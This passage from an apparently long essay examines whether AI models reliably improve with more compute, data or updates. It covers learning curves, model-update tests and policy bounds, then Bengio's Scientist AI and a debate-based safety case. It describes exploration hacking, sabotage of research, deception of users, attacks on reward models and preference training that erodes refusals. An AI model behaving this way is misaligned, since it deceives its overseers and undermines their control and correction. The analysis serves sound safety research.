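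The trend became much clearer when they trained the models on attacked texts with the correct labels. Larger models were then consistently more robust, with one exception. After ten rounds of this training on film reviews, a stronger version of the attack still fooled the smaller models about half the time, but the larger ones less than 20% of the time. Each round takes more compute for a larger model, so the gap might shrink if larger and smaller models were trained with equal compute. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that search for documents, whose robustness improved predictably with size only after training on attacks.

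Reward models are a particular worry because other models train against them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that, as far as the researchers knew, had not been trained to resist attacks. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that insert a sentence worked better on larger models. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxy reward models could withstand more optimisation, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that larger models resist deliberate attacks better.

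*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) agrees with earlier work that size alone doesn't consistently make a model more robust, while more compute for the attacker predictably makes attacks more successful. A rule about robustness therefore has to fix the attacker's compute budget, because otherwise a model could appear less robust only because the tester used more compute.

### Better on average, further apart

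Average performance can improve while some groups of users fall further behind. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to measure this. They assume that error falls with training compute F as E = αF^(−β), where β is the rate of improvement. Dividing one group's error by that of a reference group gives

G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

where γ reflects the initial gap and Δβ is the reference group's β minus the other group's. If Δβ is positive, the relative gap widens. For example, with β = 0.05 for the reference group and 0.045 for the other, a tenfold increase in compute cuts their errors by 11% and 10%. Both groups gain, but their relative gap grows by about 1.2%.

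The gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. With one of the three training datasets, error on the humanities started 29% higher than on science and technology and ended within 5%. Results for regional varieties of English were less consistent. Predictions improved for all of them, but Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell another 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points behind American English with each tenfold increase in compute. Canadian English caught up slightly. Predictions tended to improve faster for varieties from places with more English speakers online, probably because those places supply more of the training text.

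A rule that no group's results may get worse would allow all of this, since every group improved. A drafter who also objects to widening gaps must add a separate condition and say whether it applies to the ratio between groups' errors or the difference. If two groups' errors fall from 2.00 and 2.10 to 1.00 and 1.08, the relative gap grows from 5% to 8%, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

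Held and colleagues found that AI risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. A monotonicity requirement therefore needs a separate limit for each category of risk. However, their largest model used only about 1/25,000 as much training compute as the largest PaLM, so these trends may not continue at the sizes people use.

### Keeping the older model

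A developer can also apply the method of keeping the best result so far to whole models, by saving the earlier model and releasing whichever one does better in tests. With OLMo-1B, that would mean fine-tuning copies saved at several points in pretraining and choosing the one from 2.3 trillion tokens. The last 23% of the pretraining would be wasted, and the guarantee would cover only the tests on which the developer based the choice. A developer could instead run both models and send each kind of question to the better one, but the system would have to recognise which kind it had received.

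Researchers know of no general method for making pretraining monotone. Pretraining rewards better text prediction, and a model can improve at that while getting worse at a particular task. Each known remedy addresses one cause of decline: a solved example helps with a misleading question, training on attacks helps against similar attacks, and lower sharpness limits the damage from fine-tuning.

Developers almost certainly can't guarantee that a larger model will do at least as well as a smaller one on every possible task. If the larger model gets even a few questions wrong that the smaller one gets right, someone can collect those questions into a task on which the larger model does worse. A requirement about model size therefore has to list the tasks it covers, and it guarantees nothing to customers who use the model for other tasks.

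## More data and model updates

Longer pretraining can harm a model that developers later fine-tune on a different kind of text. A learner can also get worse with more data even when every training and test example comes from the same source. This matters to any developer who regularly retrains a model on newly collected data and replaces the old version.

A learning curve shows a learner's expected error at each training set size. It uses expected error because one unlucky batch of data can make any learner worse. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) therefore requires only that performance, averaged over many training sets of the same size, improve as that size grows.

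Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, turned this into a definition. Let A(Sₙ) be the model that learner A produces from n examples drawn independently from a distribution D, and let R be a model's expected error on new examples from D. The learner is locally monotone at n, for that distribution, if

E[R(A(Sₙ₊₁))] ≤ E[R(A(Sₙ))]

It is globally monotone if this inequality holds for every n and every distribution over the possible examples. Loog and colleagues also define weak monotonicity, which requires the inequality only from some sample size N onwards, so it may fail for smaller samples.

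### One example too many

One of their counterexamples uses a learner that fits a straight line through the origin, so it predicts an output by multiplying the input by a slope. In 90% of examples the input is 0.1 and the output is 1. In the other 10%, both are 1. A slope of 10 fits the common examples exactly but misses each rare one by 9. A slope of 1 fits the rare examples exactly and misses each common one by 0.9. The average error over the whole distribution is 0.81 for slope 1 and 0.90 for slope 10, so slope 1 is better.

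The learner picks the slope with the smallest total error on its training examples, and the smaller slope if there is a tie. With 11 examples, one of them rare, slope 1 is off by 0.9 on each of the ten common examples, a total of 9, and slope 10 is off by 9 on the rare one. The totals tie, so the learner picks slope 1. With one more common example, the total error for slope 1 rises to 9.9, so the learner switches to slope 10. From 12 examples onwards, it needs at least two rare examples to pick slope 1, the right answer.

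| Training examples | 1 | 11 | 12 | 22 | 23 | 33 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking slope 10 | 90% | 31% | 66% | 34% | 59% | 35% | 55% |
| Expected error | 0.891 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.841 | 0.863 | 0.841 | 0.860 |

The expected error jumps after every eleventh example. The jumps shrink as the error approaches 0.81, but they never stop. A learner with 33 examples does slightly worse than one with 11.

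Loog and colleagues studied linear models without an intercept that minimise squared error, absolute error or the hinge loss (a standard loss for classifiers). They proved that at every sample size, however large, there is some distribution on which one more example raises the expected error. They measured each learner by the same loss it minimises, so a mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation loss can't explain the result.

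Some learners are globally monotone. One estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. Another memorises its training examples and returns the most common label it has seen for an identical input. It gives a default answer for every other input, so it learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen.

Learning theory has long provided upper bounds on error that fall as data grows, but these don't establish monotonicity, because the actual error can rise while staying below a falling bound. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) states that a learner which minimises its training errors is monotone if it chooses from a finite set of classifiers, but its argument shows only that the upper bound falls.

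A learner choosing between just two classifiers can do worse on average with more data. Suppose that only the first classifier is right on 2% of cases, only the second is right on another 1%, and they agree on the rest. The learner picks whichever made fewer training errors, or the first if they tie. With one example, it picks the worse classifier 1% of the time. With two, it does so 1.95% of the time, because it has two chances to see a misleading case and the other example probably won't offset it.

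### The bump where examples equal parameters

A much larger rise can occur when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, many models fit the training data perfectly, and the program can choose one with small coefficients. As the two numbers approach each other, the program has fewer such models to choose from, and fitting every random error in the data exactly often takes very large coefficients. With many more examples than parameters, the random errors average out.

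For linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs, the size of the bump has an exact formula. Let d be the number of parameters, S the variance in the output that the inputs explain, and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

S(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) when n < d − 1

σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1

With d = 100, S = 1 and σ² = 0.25, this gives:

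| Training examples | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected extra error | 0.93 | 0.76 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The expected error is infinite between 99 and 101 examples. A developer who started with 50 examples would need 135 in total to get the error back down to where it started.

Robert Duin demonstrated the effect in a simple classifier in 1995, and researchers called it "peaking". It attracted new attention when researchers found it in neural networks and renamed it "double descent" because the error falls, rises and falls again.

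The usual fix is regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, used held-out data to tune the penalty's strength each time new data arrived. This removed the bump from the average learning curve, both on artificial data designed to cause it and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a similar result for some linear regression problems.

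Good's theorem, which shows that free evidence can't on average hurt a Bayesian with the correct prior, helps explain why. If the true coefficients come from a bell curve with a known spread, regression with the best penalty is equivalent to Bayesian updating from the correct prior. But the penalty has to be right. In one example from Loog and colleagues, a small penalty that shrank on a fixed schedule made a monotone learner non-monotone.

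Tuning didn't help with another problem, called dipping, in which a learner does best with a limited amount of data and gets permanently worse with more. Suppose one class of points lies around 0, while half of the other class lies around −2 and half around 2. A simple classifier assigns each new point to the class with the nearer average. With very little data, the second class's average may fall near 2, and the classifier gets everything right except the half near −2. With unlimited data, both averages are 0, and it can only guess. More data doesn't fix this, because no setting of this classifier separates the classes and it doesn't directly minimise its error rate.

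### Replacing a model only if the new one wins

Viering and colleagues also proposed a rule that doesn't depend on the cause of the decline. It applies the keep-the-best idea to successive models, with a statistical test as the judge:

1. When a batch of new data arrives, split it into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Add the training part to all the earlier data and train a new model.
3. Run the new model and the current one on the held-out part, and count the cases where exactly one of them is right.
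4. Calculate how likely the new model would be to win at least that many of these cases if the two were equally good. Replace the current model only if this probability is at most α, typically 5%.
5. Add the held-out part to the training data for the next round.

If the models disagree on eight held-out cases and the new one is right on seven, the probability is 9/256, or 3.5%, so the new model replaces the old one. If it is right on six out of seven, the probability is 6.25%, and the old model stays. Four out of four also gives 6.25%, so no new model could pass with only four held-out examples. Viering and colleagues saw the rule keep rejecting new models this way when the held-out batches were small and α was strict.

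They proved that the probability of the error never rising over n rounds is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. This lower bound is weak for long runs: at α = 5%, it is 60% for 10 rounds but only 0.05% for 150. To be 95% sure that the error never rises over 150 rounds, a developer would have to set α at about 0.03%, and a new model would then need at least twelve wins without a loss.

In experiments the rule did far better than its guarantee. The table shows the average error over a whole run and the share of updates after which the error rose.

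| Method | Peaking data: error | Worse updates | Dipping data: error | Worse updates | MNIST: error | Worse updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the newest model | 19.8% | 31% | 49% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Replace if better on held-out data | 19.5% | 23% | 45% | 37% | 40% | 12% |
| Replace if significantly better | 20.8% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Tune the regularisation | 14.7% | 43% | 49% | 50% | 35% | 45% |

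The significance test almost eliminated harmful updates. It raised the average error by one percentage point on the peaking data and lowered it on the other two datasets. Without the test, picking the model with the better score still let many worse models through, because the held-out batches had only 20 or 40 examples.

Tuned regularisation had the lowest error on two of the three datasets, and its average curve on those two had no bump, but more than four in ten of its updates made the model worse. A developer has only one run, so a smooth average curve doesn't protect customers from a bad update. The increases in error were probably small, since the average kept improving, and most customers would reasonably prefer this method to one that never makes the model worse but has an error rate six percentage points higher. A strict rule that no update may make the model worse would still forbid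 it.

### Monotone on average, for every distribution

In 1996, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no learner could approach the lowest possible error for every distribution and also be monotone for every distribution, meaning that its expected error rate never rises when it gets another example. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2022) constructs a learner that does both. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any learning algorithm to one that is monotone for every distribution, provided the algorithm sorts inputs into a finite number of classes.

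Testing each new model before adopting it isn't enough to guarantee that expected error never rises as data is added. If the new model is worse than the old one, any test on a finite sample will sometimes favor it anyway, which pushes the expected error above the old model's. Bousquet and colleagues compensate for these mistakes by adding random noise to the output and reducing the noise as the data grows.

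The algorithm divides its data into blocks, each four times as large as the last. It swaps the model's labels at random with probability 1/(2√n), where n is the number of examples in the block. When the block grows from 64 examples to 256, this probability falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. The chance of switching to a worse model is also at most 3.125%. The algorithm has already checked whether the model would do better with its labels systematically swapped, so on average even a bad model does no worse than guessing. A wrong switch can therefore lower accuracy by at most the difference between the old model and guessing, and removing noise raises accuracy by at least as much.

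The converted learner needs more data than the original to do as well. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, given m examples, its error is about what the original's would be with somewhere between m/30 and m examples, plus a term that shrinks roughly as √(log m / m). The converted learner uses most of its examples to choose between models and set the noise. The block sizes imply that at most a seventh of the examples train the latest candidate, and that this share falls to about one twenty-eighth just before a new block becomes available.

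In the master's thesis *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Kam (2023) calculated how many examples the algorithm can need before it replaces a model. It does so only if the new model beats the old one by a safety margin, which is very wide for small samples. In a problem with three equally common classes, even a perfect new model couldn't replace the initial guess until the algorithm had 38,229 examples. For two classes, the margin is much narrower, and the same calculation gives 597.

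Kam tried to save data by letting the held-out sample grow by a fixed amount each round instead of fourfold. Choosing between two fixed models is then monotone, as is choosing among more than two if their errors are independent. But the guarantee fails when a new candidate is added each round, because a worse new model always has some chance of being chosen. Kam suggests that a developer who just wants the best model might do better by training at several data sizes and comparing all the resulting models on one held-out set.

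*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) presents a method that covers any bounded loss, not only error rates, but gives up certainty about the average. The method replaces a model only when the new one's average loss on the data so far is lower by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. With a probability that the developer chooses, the true loss then never rises after an initial number of examples. The final model's excess loss (its loss above the best achievable) is at most three times that of the original algorithm, plus a term that is often smaller. For example, if the original algorithm is 2 points above the best achievable loss, the monotone version could be 6 points above it. The factor of three can be brought closer to one by allowing a larger extra term.

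Mhammedi first claimed that a variant was monotone in expectation too, but Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake. The corrected theorem allows the expected loss to rise by up to 1/tᵇ at the t-th example, where the developer picks b. With b = 2, the rises allowed after the first 1,000 examples total about 0.001, which few users would notice. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the method trains a model for every sample size up to n. This can take n times as long as training once, which is impractical for a large language model.

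*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) raises the question of whether there is always a trade-off between monotonicity and speed of learning. Bousquet and colleagues showed that the loss of speed need not be large in theory, but left open whether a monotone learner can match the fastest possible rates.

### Updating an agent's policy

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the update problem. A developer collects data with the current policy, estimates which actions would have been better, and shifts the policy towards them. Those estimates apply to the situations the old policy encountered, but the new policy will encounter others.

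*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) deals with this by changing the policy only a little. Its method, conservative policy iteration, follows the supposedly better policy with a small probability α and the old one the rest of the time. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible error from unfamiliar situations grows with α². If the predicted gain is real, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

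Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the bound to other kinds of policy change in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO):

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

J is the policy's true expected reward. L is an estimate of J that assumes the new policy meets the same situations as the old one. KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' choices in any situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and ε is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's average. Keeping the old policy makes the right-hand side equal J(old), so a policy that maximises the right-hand side has a true expected reward of at least J(old).

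The guarantee allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. TRPO's experiments limited the KL divergence to 0.01 nats per update. At that limit, the predicted gain can't exceed about 14, while the penalty for a policy that reaches the limit in every situation is 396. Even in the best case, the bound would guarantee an improvement only if the KL divergence were roughly 800 times smaller.

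TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a cap on the KL divergence. It caps the average over situations instead of the maximum, and estimates everything from samples. These changes make training fast enough to be useful, but the proof no longer applies. Nor does it cover later methods that limit each update by other means. Small steps make a bad update less likely, but a developer can't cite the theorem as evidence that an update was safe.

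*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) is closer to the significance test for classifiers. The method estimates a new policy's reward from records of the old one, weighting each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. It then calculates a lower confidence limit and returns the new policy only if that limit beats the required baseline. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The weighting works less well in long tasks, because a few episodes can dominate the estimate. For example, if the new policy makes each of 100 recorded actions 10% more likely, that episode gets a weight of nearly 14,000.

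Another option is for the new policy to copy the old one wherever data is scarce. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), if the records contain too few examples of an action in a given situation, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the old policy did, and it optimises only the rest. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. Counting examples works in a small simulated world where situations repeat, but conversations with a language model almost never repeat, so its developers would need another way to measure how familiar a situation is.

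These guarantees apply only to the reward the developer measured. If that reward is a proxy, the true reward can fall even when the theorems hold.

### When a preference lowers the preferred answer

A developer who trains a model on the comparison "answer y is better than answer z" presumably expects it to give y more often. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, tested this with DPO on six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing scores before and after each training step, they found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

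*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where both answers ended up less likely than before. The paper links the problem to pairs of similar answers.

The reason is that answers share parameters. Suppose that raising one parameter adds 1 to y's score and 2 to z's. The only way to widen y's lead over z is to lower the parameter, which reduces both scores.

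Bareilles and colleagues proved that one kind of monotonicity does hold. If a model is at a well-defined minimum of its training loss, and the developer adds a comparison ranking y above z with a very small weight, the gap between their scores shifts in y's favor. But the result can still be undesirable. If y's probability falls from 20% to 10% and z's from 20% to 2%, y goes from being as likely as z to five times as likely. The share of all other answers rises from 60% to 88%, and the comparison contains no information about whether those are any good.

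This can undo safety training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Stronger guarantees exist for simpler models. If every answer has a separate score, adding a comparison in y's favour always makes y more likely, but the model learns nothing about answers nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) describes a class of linear models that can generalise to new answers and still guarantee monotonicity. Bareilles and colleagues consider a guarantee about the preferred answer's own score highly unlikely for language models, because their sufficient condition involves every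 possible response to a prompt. A developer who adds preference data should therefore measure how often the model gives the preferred kind of answer, not only how often it ranks the pair correctly.

### Better on average, newly wrong

An update can pass a significance test and still break cases that the old model got right. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, these broken cases could make up anywhere from 0 to 8% of all cases, and they make up 7.2% if the two models' errors are independent. The drop in the error rate equals the share of cases fixed minus the share broken, so the same 2-point drop could come from fixing 2% of cases and breaking none, or from fixing 10% and breaking 8%.

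When an update changes which answers are wrong, users who have learned which answers to double-check will keep trusting the others and may miss new errors among them. In the AISI comparison, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, which suggests that such changes are common.

The test that Viering and colleagues use already counts both the cases an update fixes and the cases it breaks. Suppose an update fixes 60 of 1,000 held-out cases and breaks 30. It passes easily, because a model only as good as the old one would have about a 0.1% chance of doing so well, but 3% of cases newly fail. A rule-writer can ask the developer to report both numbers and can set a separate limit on broken cases. A limit of zero would block almost every update to a large model, so it makes more sense to apply it only to a short list of critical cases.

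Training can also reduce the number of new failures. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) train the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. This is a reasonable way to protect existing users, but the developer has to be careful not to preserve the old model's mistakes too.

Counting right and wrong answers can also miss a change in how a model behaves. Suppose a company's new model is more capable than its current one, but deceives users more often and sometimes goes beyond the tasks they authorised. A release rule based only on average capability would allow its release. If the company also requires every model to meet a fixed standard in tests of such behaviour, the new model fails and customers keep the old one.

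A company standard of this kind sets a minimum without requiring monotonicity, so a new model can be noticeably worse than the old one and still pass if the old one was well above the standard. A new model can also improve on an old one that was below the standard and still fail. A developer who wants to protect existing customers needs to compare the new model with the one it replaces, and a developer worried about serious harm needs the minimum standard as well.

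Trying again with a revised model is sensible after a failed test, but repeated attempts make the test less reliable. If a developer submits ten candidates that are no better than the current model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The danger is greater if the developer uses the results to adjust the next candidate, because the test cases are then no longer held out. Viering and colleagues avoid this by using fresh data in every round. A company that runs the same safety tests on each new model would need to replace them regularly for the same protection.

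## Safety arguments that promise improvement with compute

In the cases so far, developers had to stop extra compute from making a system worse. Some researchers hope to build systems that become safer with more compute, a goal *The Sweet Lesson* proposed. Their arguments usually start from an ideal case, such as unlimited training or perfect play, so a rule-maker needs to know what they establish about realistic compute budgets.

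### A predictor with one right answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and pursue no goals of its own. The paper argues that the system would become safer and more accurate with more computing power. It would be trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by updating a broad prior belief on all the training data. A given prior and dataset have only one posterior, and the training loss is lowest when the model matches it, so more compute should bring the model closer to it.

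They contrast this with current AI systems, which they say tend to become more prone to misalignment and deception with more training compute. That contrast is too broad. Howe and colleagues, for instance, trained text classifiers on attacked examples and found that larger models were more robust. But ordinary training does lack a target that would make a model honest. A language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes and lies, and then to give answers that raters like.

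*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software first rewrites the training text so that a claim on a website becomes a record that the website made the claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The model, called the Predictor, has to estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

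The developers must also never reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This should encourage a kind of neutrality. The paper illustrates it with a number that moves up or down at random, in a direction that the Predictor's forecasts influence. A neutral Predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete.

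An appendix gives the simplest safety result. With enough training compute, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior's, and the guardrail's decisions approach those it would make using the exact posterior. If the system would be acceptably safe with the exact posterior, it is acceptably safe in the limit.

This guarantee is asymptotic, so failures remain possible at every finite budget. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% estimated risk of harm, and the posterior risk is 10%. At four rising budgets, the Predictor estimates 40%, 2%, 15% and 11%. Each estimate is closer to the posterior than the one before, yet the second lets the action through. Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor's error rate "need not decrease monotonically" with finite data or compute. They also show that if the Predictor converges to the posterior, overconfident answers become rare.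 For example, the share of questions where it assigns more than 95% probability to a claim whose posterior probability is below 90% tends to zero, though the few that remain could be the ones that matter most.

The limit result also assumes that the exact posterior would keep the system safe over its whole period of use, but many small risks can add up. The paper measures risk in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 and these increases accumulate, the total increase of 10 would turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Someone therefore has to check the whole sequence of answers for each kind of harm, as well as set a limit for each answer.

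### Danger on the way to the limit

Training might pass through dangerous Predictors before it gets close to the posterior. The paper's main theorem addresses this worry by bounding the risk at every training step.

Training involves chance, starting with the random initial values of the model's parameters, so the theorem treats the Predictor at each step as a random draw from many possible ones. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss and uses two quantities:

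- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts.
- C is the most by which training multiplies a band's initial share of dangerous Predictors, at any step.

At every step, then,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof uses the fact that the chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the shares in the different bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. Every share is at most C × R, so their average is too.

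If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million throughout training. The theorem limits the risk, much as a floor guarantee sets a minimum on quality, but it doesn't rule out the system becoming more dangerous with more training. In this example, the risk could start at one in a billion and grow a thousandfold without exceeding the bound.

The ceiling also applies to each step separately, so the risk can add up across saved copies of the model. A developer who saves 1,000 copies during training could face a chance of up to one in 1,000 that at least one of them is dangerous. The theorem also covers only changes in the number of training steps. A larger model or a new dataset has its own R and C, so the theorem can't show that a larger Predictor is at least as safe as a smaller one.

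### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 safety-critical moments in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

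The paper stresses that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all 10,000 came from a single mistaken belief, such as that gradual encouragement is always harmless, the share could be close to 1%. Neural networks reuse the same parameters for many questions, so related errors are likely to occur together. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

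The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors in a band. But it might favour them indirectly. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data probably chooses its outputs for their effects, because such a model is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. If so, training for accuracy would make dangerous Predictors more common. A commenter objected that this argument imagines an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas developers usually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate.

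The 2026 paper responds that a harmful Predictor would still have to misjudge many safety questions, whatever its internal workings. The design requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so these mistakes would raise the loss. This is a reasonable defence against a Predictor that is wrong about harm in general, but it is weaker against one that is wrong only in a few rare situations, because those errors would add very little to an average loss.

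Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. If one in a million were dangerous, the Predictors a developer could afford to train would almost never include one.

### What the argument leaves out

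LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, published a summary of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but also that the paper offers a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The paper's own list of what it doesn't establish is long:

- It covers hidden goals in the Predictor, and excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute.
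- It doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.
- It measures safety by the posterior, which may itself underestimate a hazard if the data contains too little evidence of it.
- It leaves out attacks through malicious prompts, and cases where someone has manipulated the prior or the training data.
- It doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact.
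- It only partly solves the problem of getting a model to report everything it has learned.

The first exclusion matters most for a monotonicity rule, since honest mistakes at finite compute are the errors that might get worse from one budget to the next. The second limits the claim that accuracy brings safety, because a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

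Critics doubt that the model would remain free of goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world was wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design would suffer the same alignment failures as agents.

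*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another objection, arguing from its theorems that Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. If Scientist AI were instead about as capable as the system it guards, and cost about the same to run, the paper argues that there would be little reason to use the untrusted system at all. One possible reason is that the untrusted system already exists. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that a Predictor could improve the monitors that companies already run. Training a frontier-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. A guarantee that needs "enough compute" has little practical use if its developers can't pay for that compute.

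### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a method of training models on questions that their supervisors can't answer unaided. Two strong models argue for different answers, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because an able opponent will point out the flaws. If so, stronger debaters would make it easier for the judge to decide correctly.

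A complete argument may be far too long for the judge to read. If every claim rests on three others for ten levels, the bottom level has 59,049 claims. The debaters therefore follow a single branch, examining one disputed claim at each level, and the judge rules only on the last claim. Strong debaters can foresee which branch would expose a mistake, so one short debate can replace checking the whole argument. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited compute, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge with modest compute can settle even questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

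Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how a developer might use this to argue that a real system is safe. Most of the team works at AISI. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research. The developer has to defend four claims:

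1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues use the term "asymptotic guarantee" for an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. Their version needs evidence that a finite training run got close enough to the equilibrium, but it doesn't need infinite compute.

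### Making the argument work at finite compute

A reward that has stopped rising is weak evidence for the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and more training steps wouldn't necessarily fix it. One suggested test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't avoiding winning strategies. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they regard as a major gap.

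The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find using a realistic amount of compute. To prevent this, the sketch relies on a newer form of debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The method works only if small errors in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. Lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The method gives no answer to questions this sensitive, which is safe but not very useful.

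The judges also have to be good enough. Random errors should average out over many debates, but the debaters will learn in training to exploit a consistent bias, and more compute could make them better at it.

For the third claim, the company keeps judging the system's actions by debate and retraining it as it works. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε the share of mistakes that training leaves. Leaving out constants, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most about

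ρk√T + ρεT

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε = 1%, the total bound is 1,100 for 10,000 decisions and 20,000 for a million. The bound per decision falls from 0.11 to 0.02 and cannot go below 0.01, while the total keeps growing. More use therefore looks safer or more dangerous depending on whether the rule counts harm per decision or in total.

The fourth claim can fail if the system works for longer. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the system makes mistakes in 1% of its actions. A run of 1,000 actions contains about 10 mistakes, too few for sabotage even if the system coordinates all of them. A run of 10,000 contains about 100, which is enough. The company would have to cut the error rate before it allowed longer runs. It would also have to reset the datacentre reliably between runs so that their mistakes can't add up.

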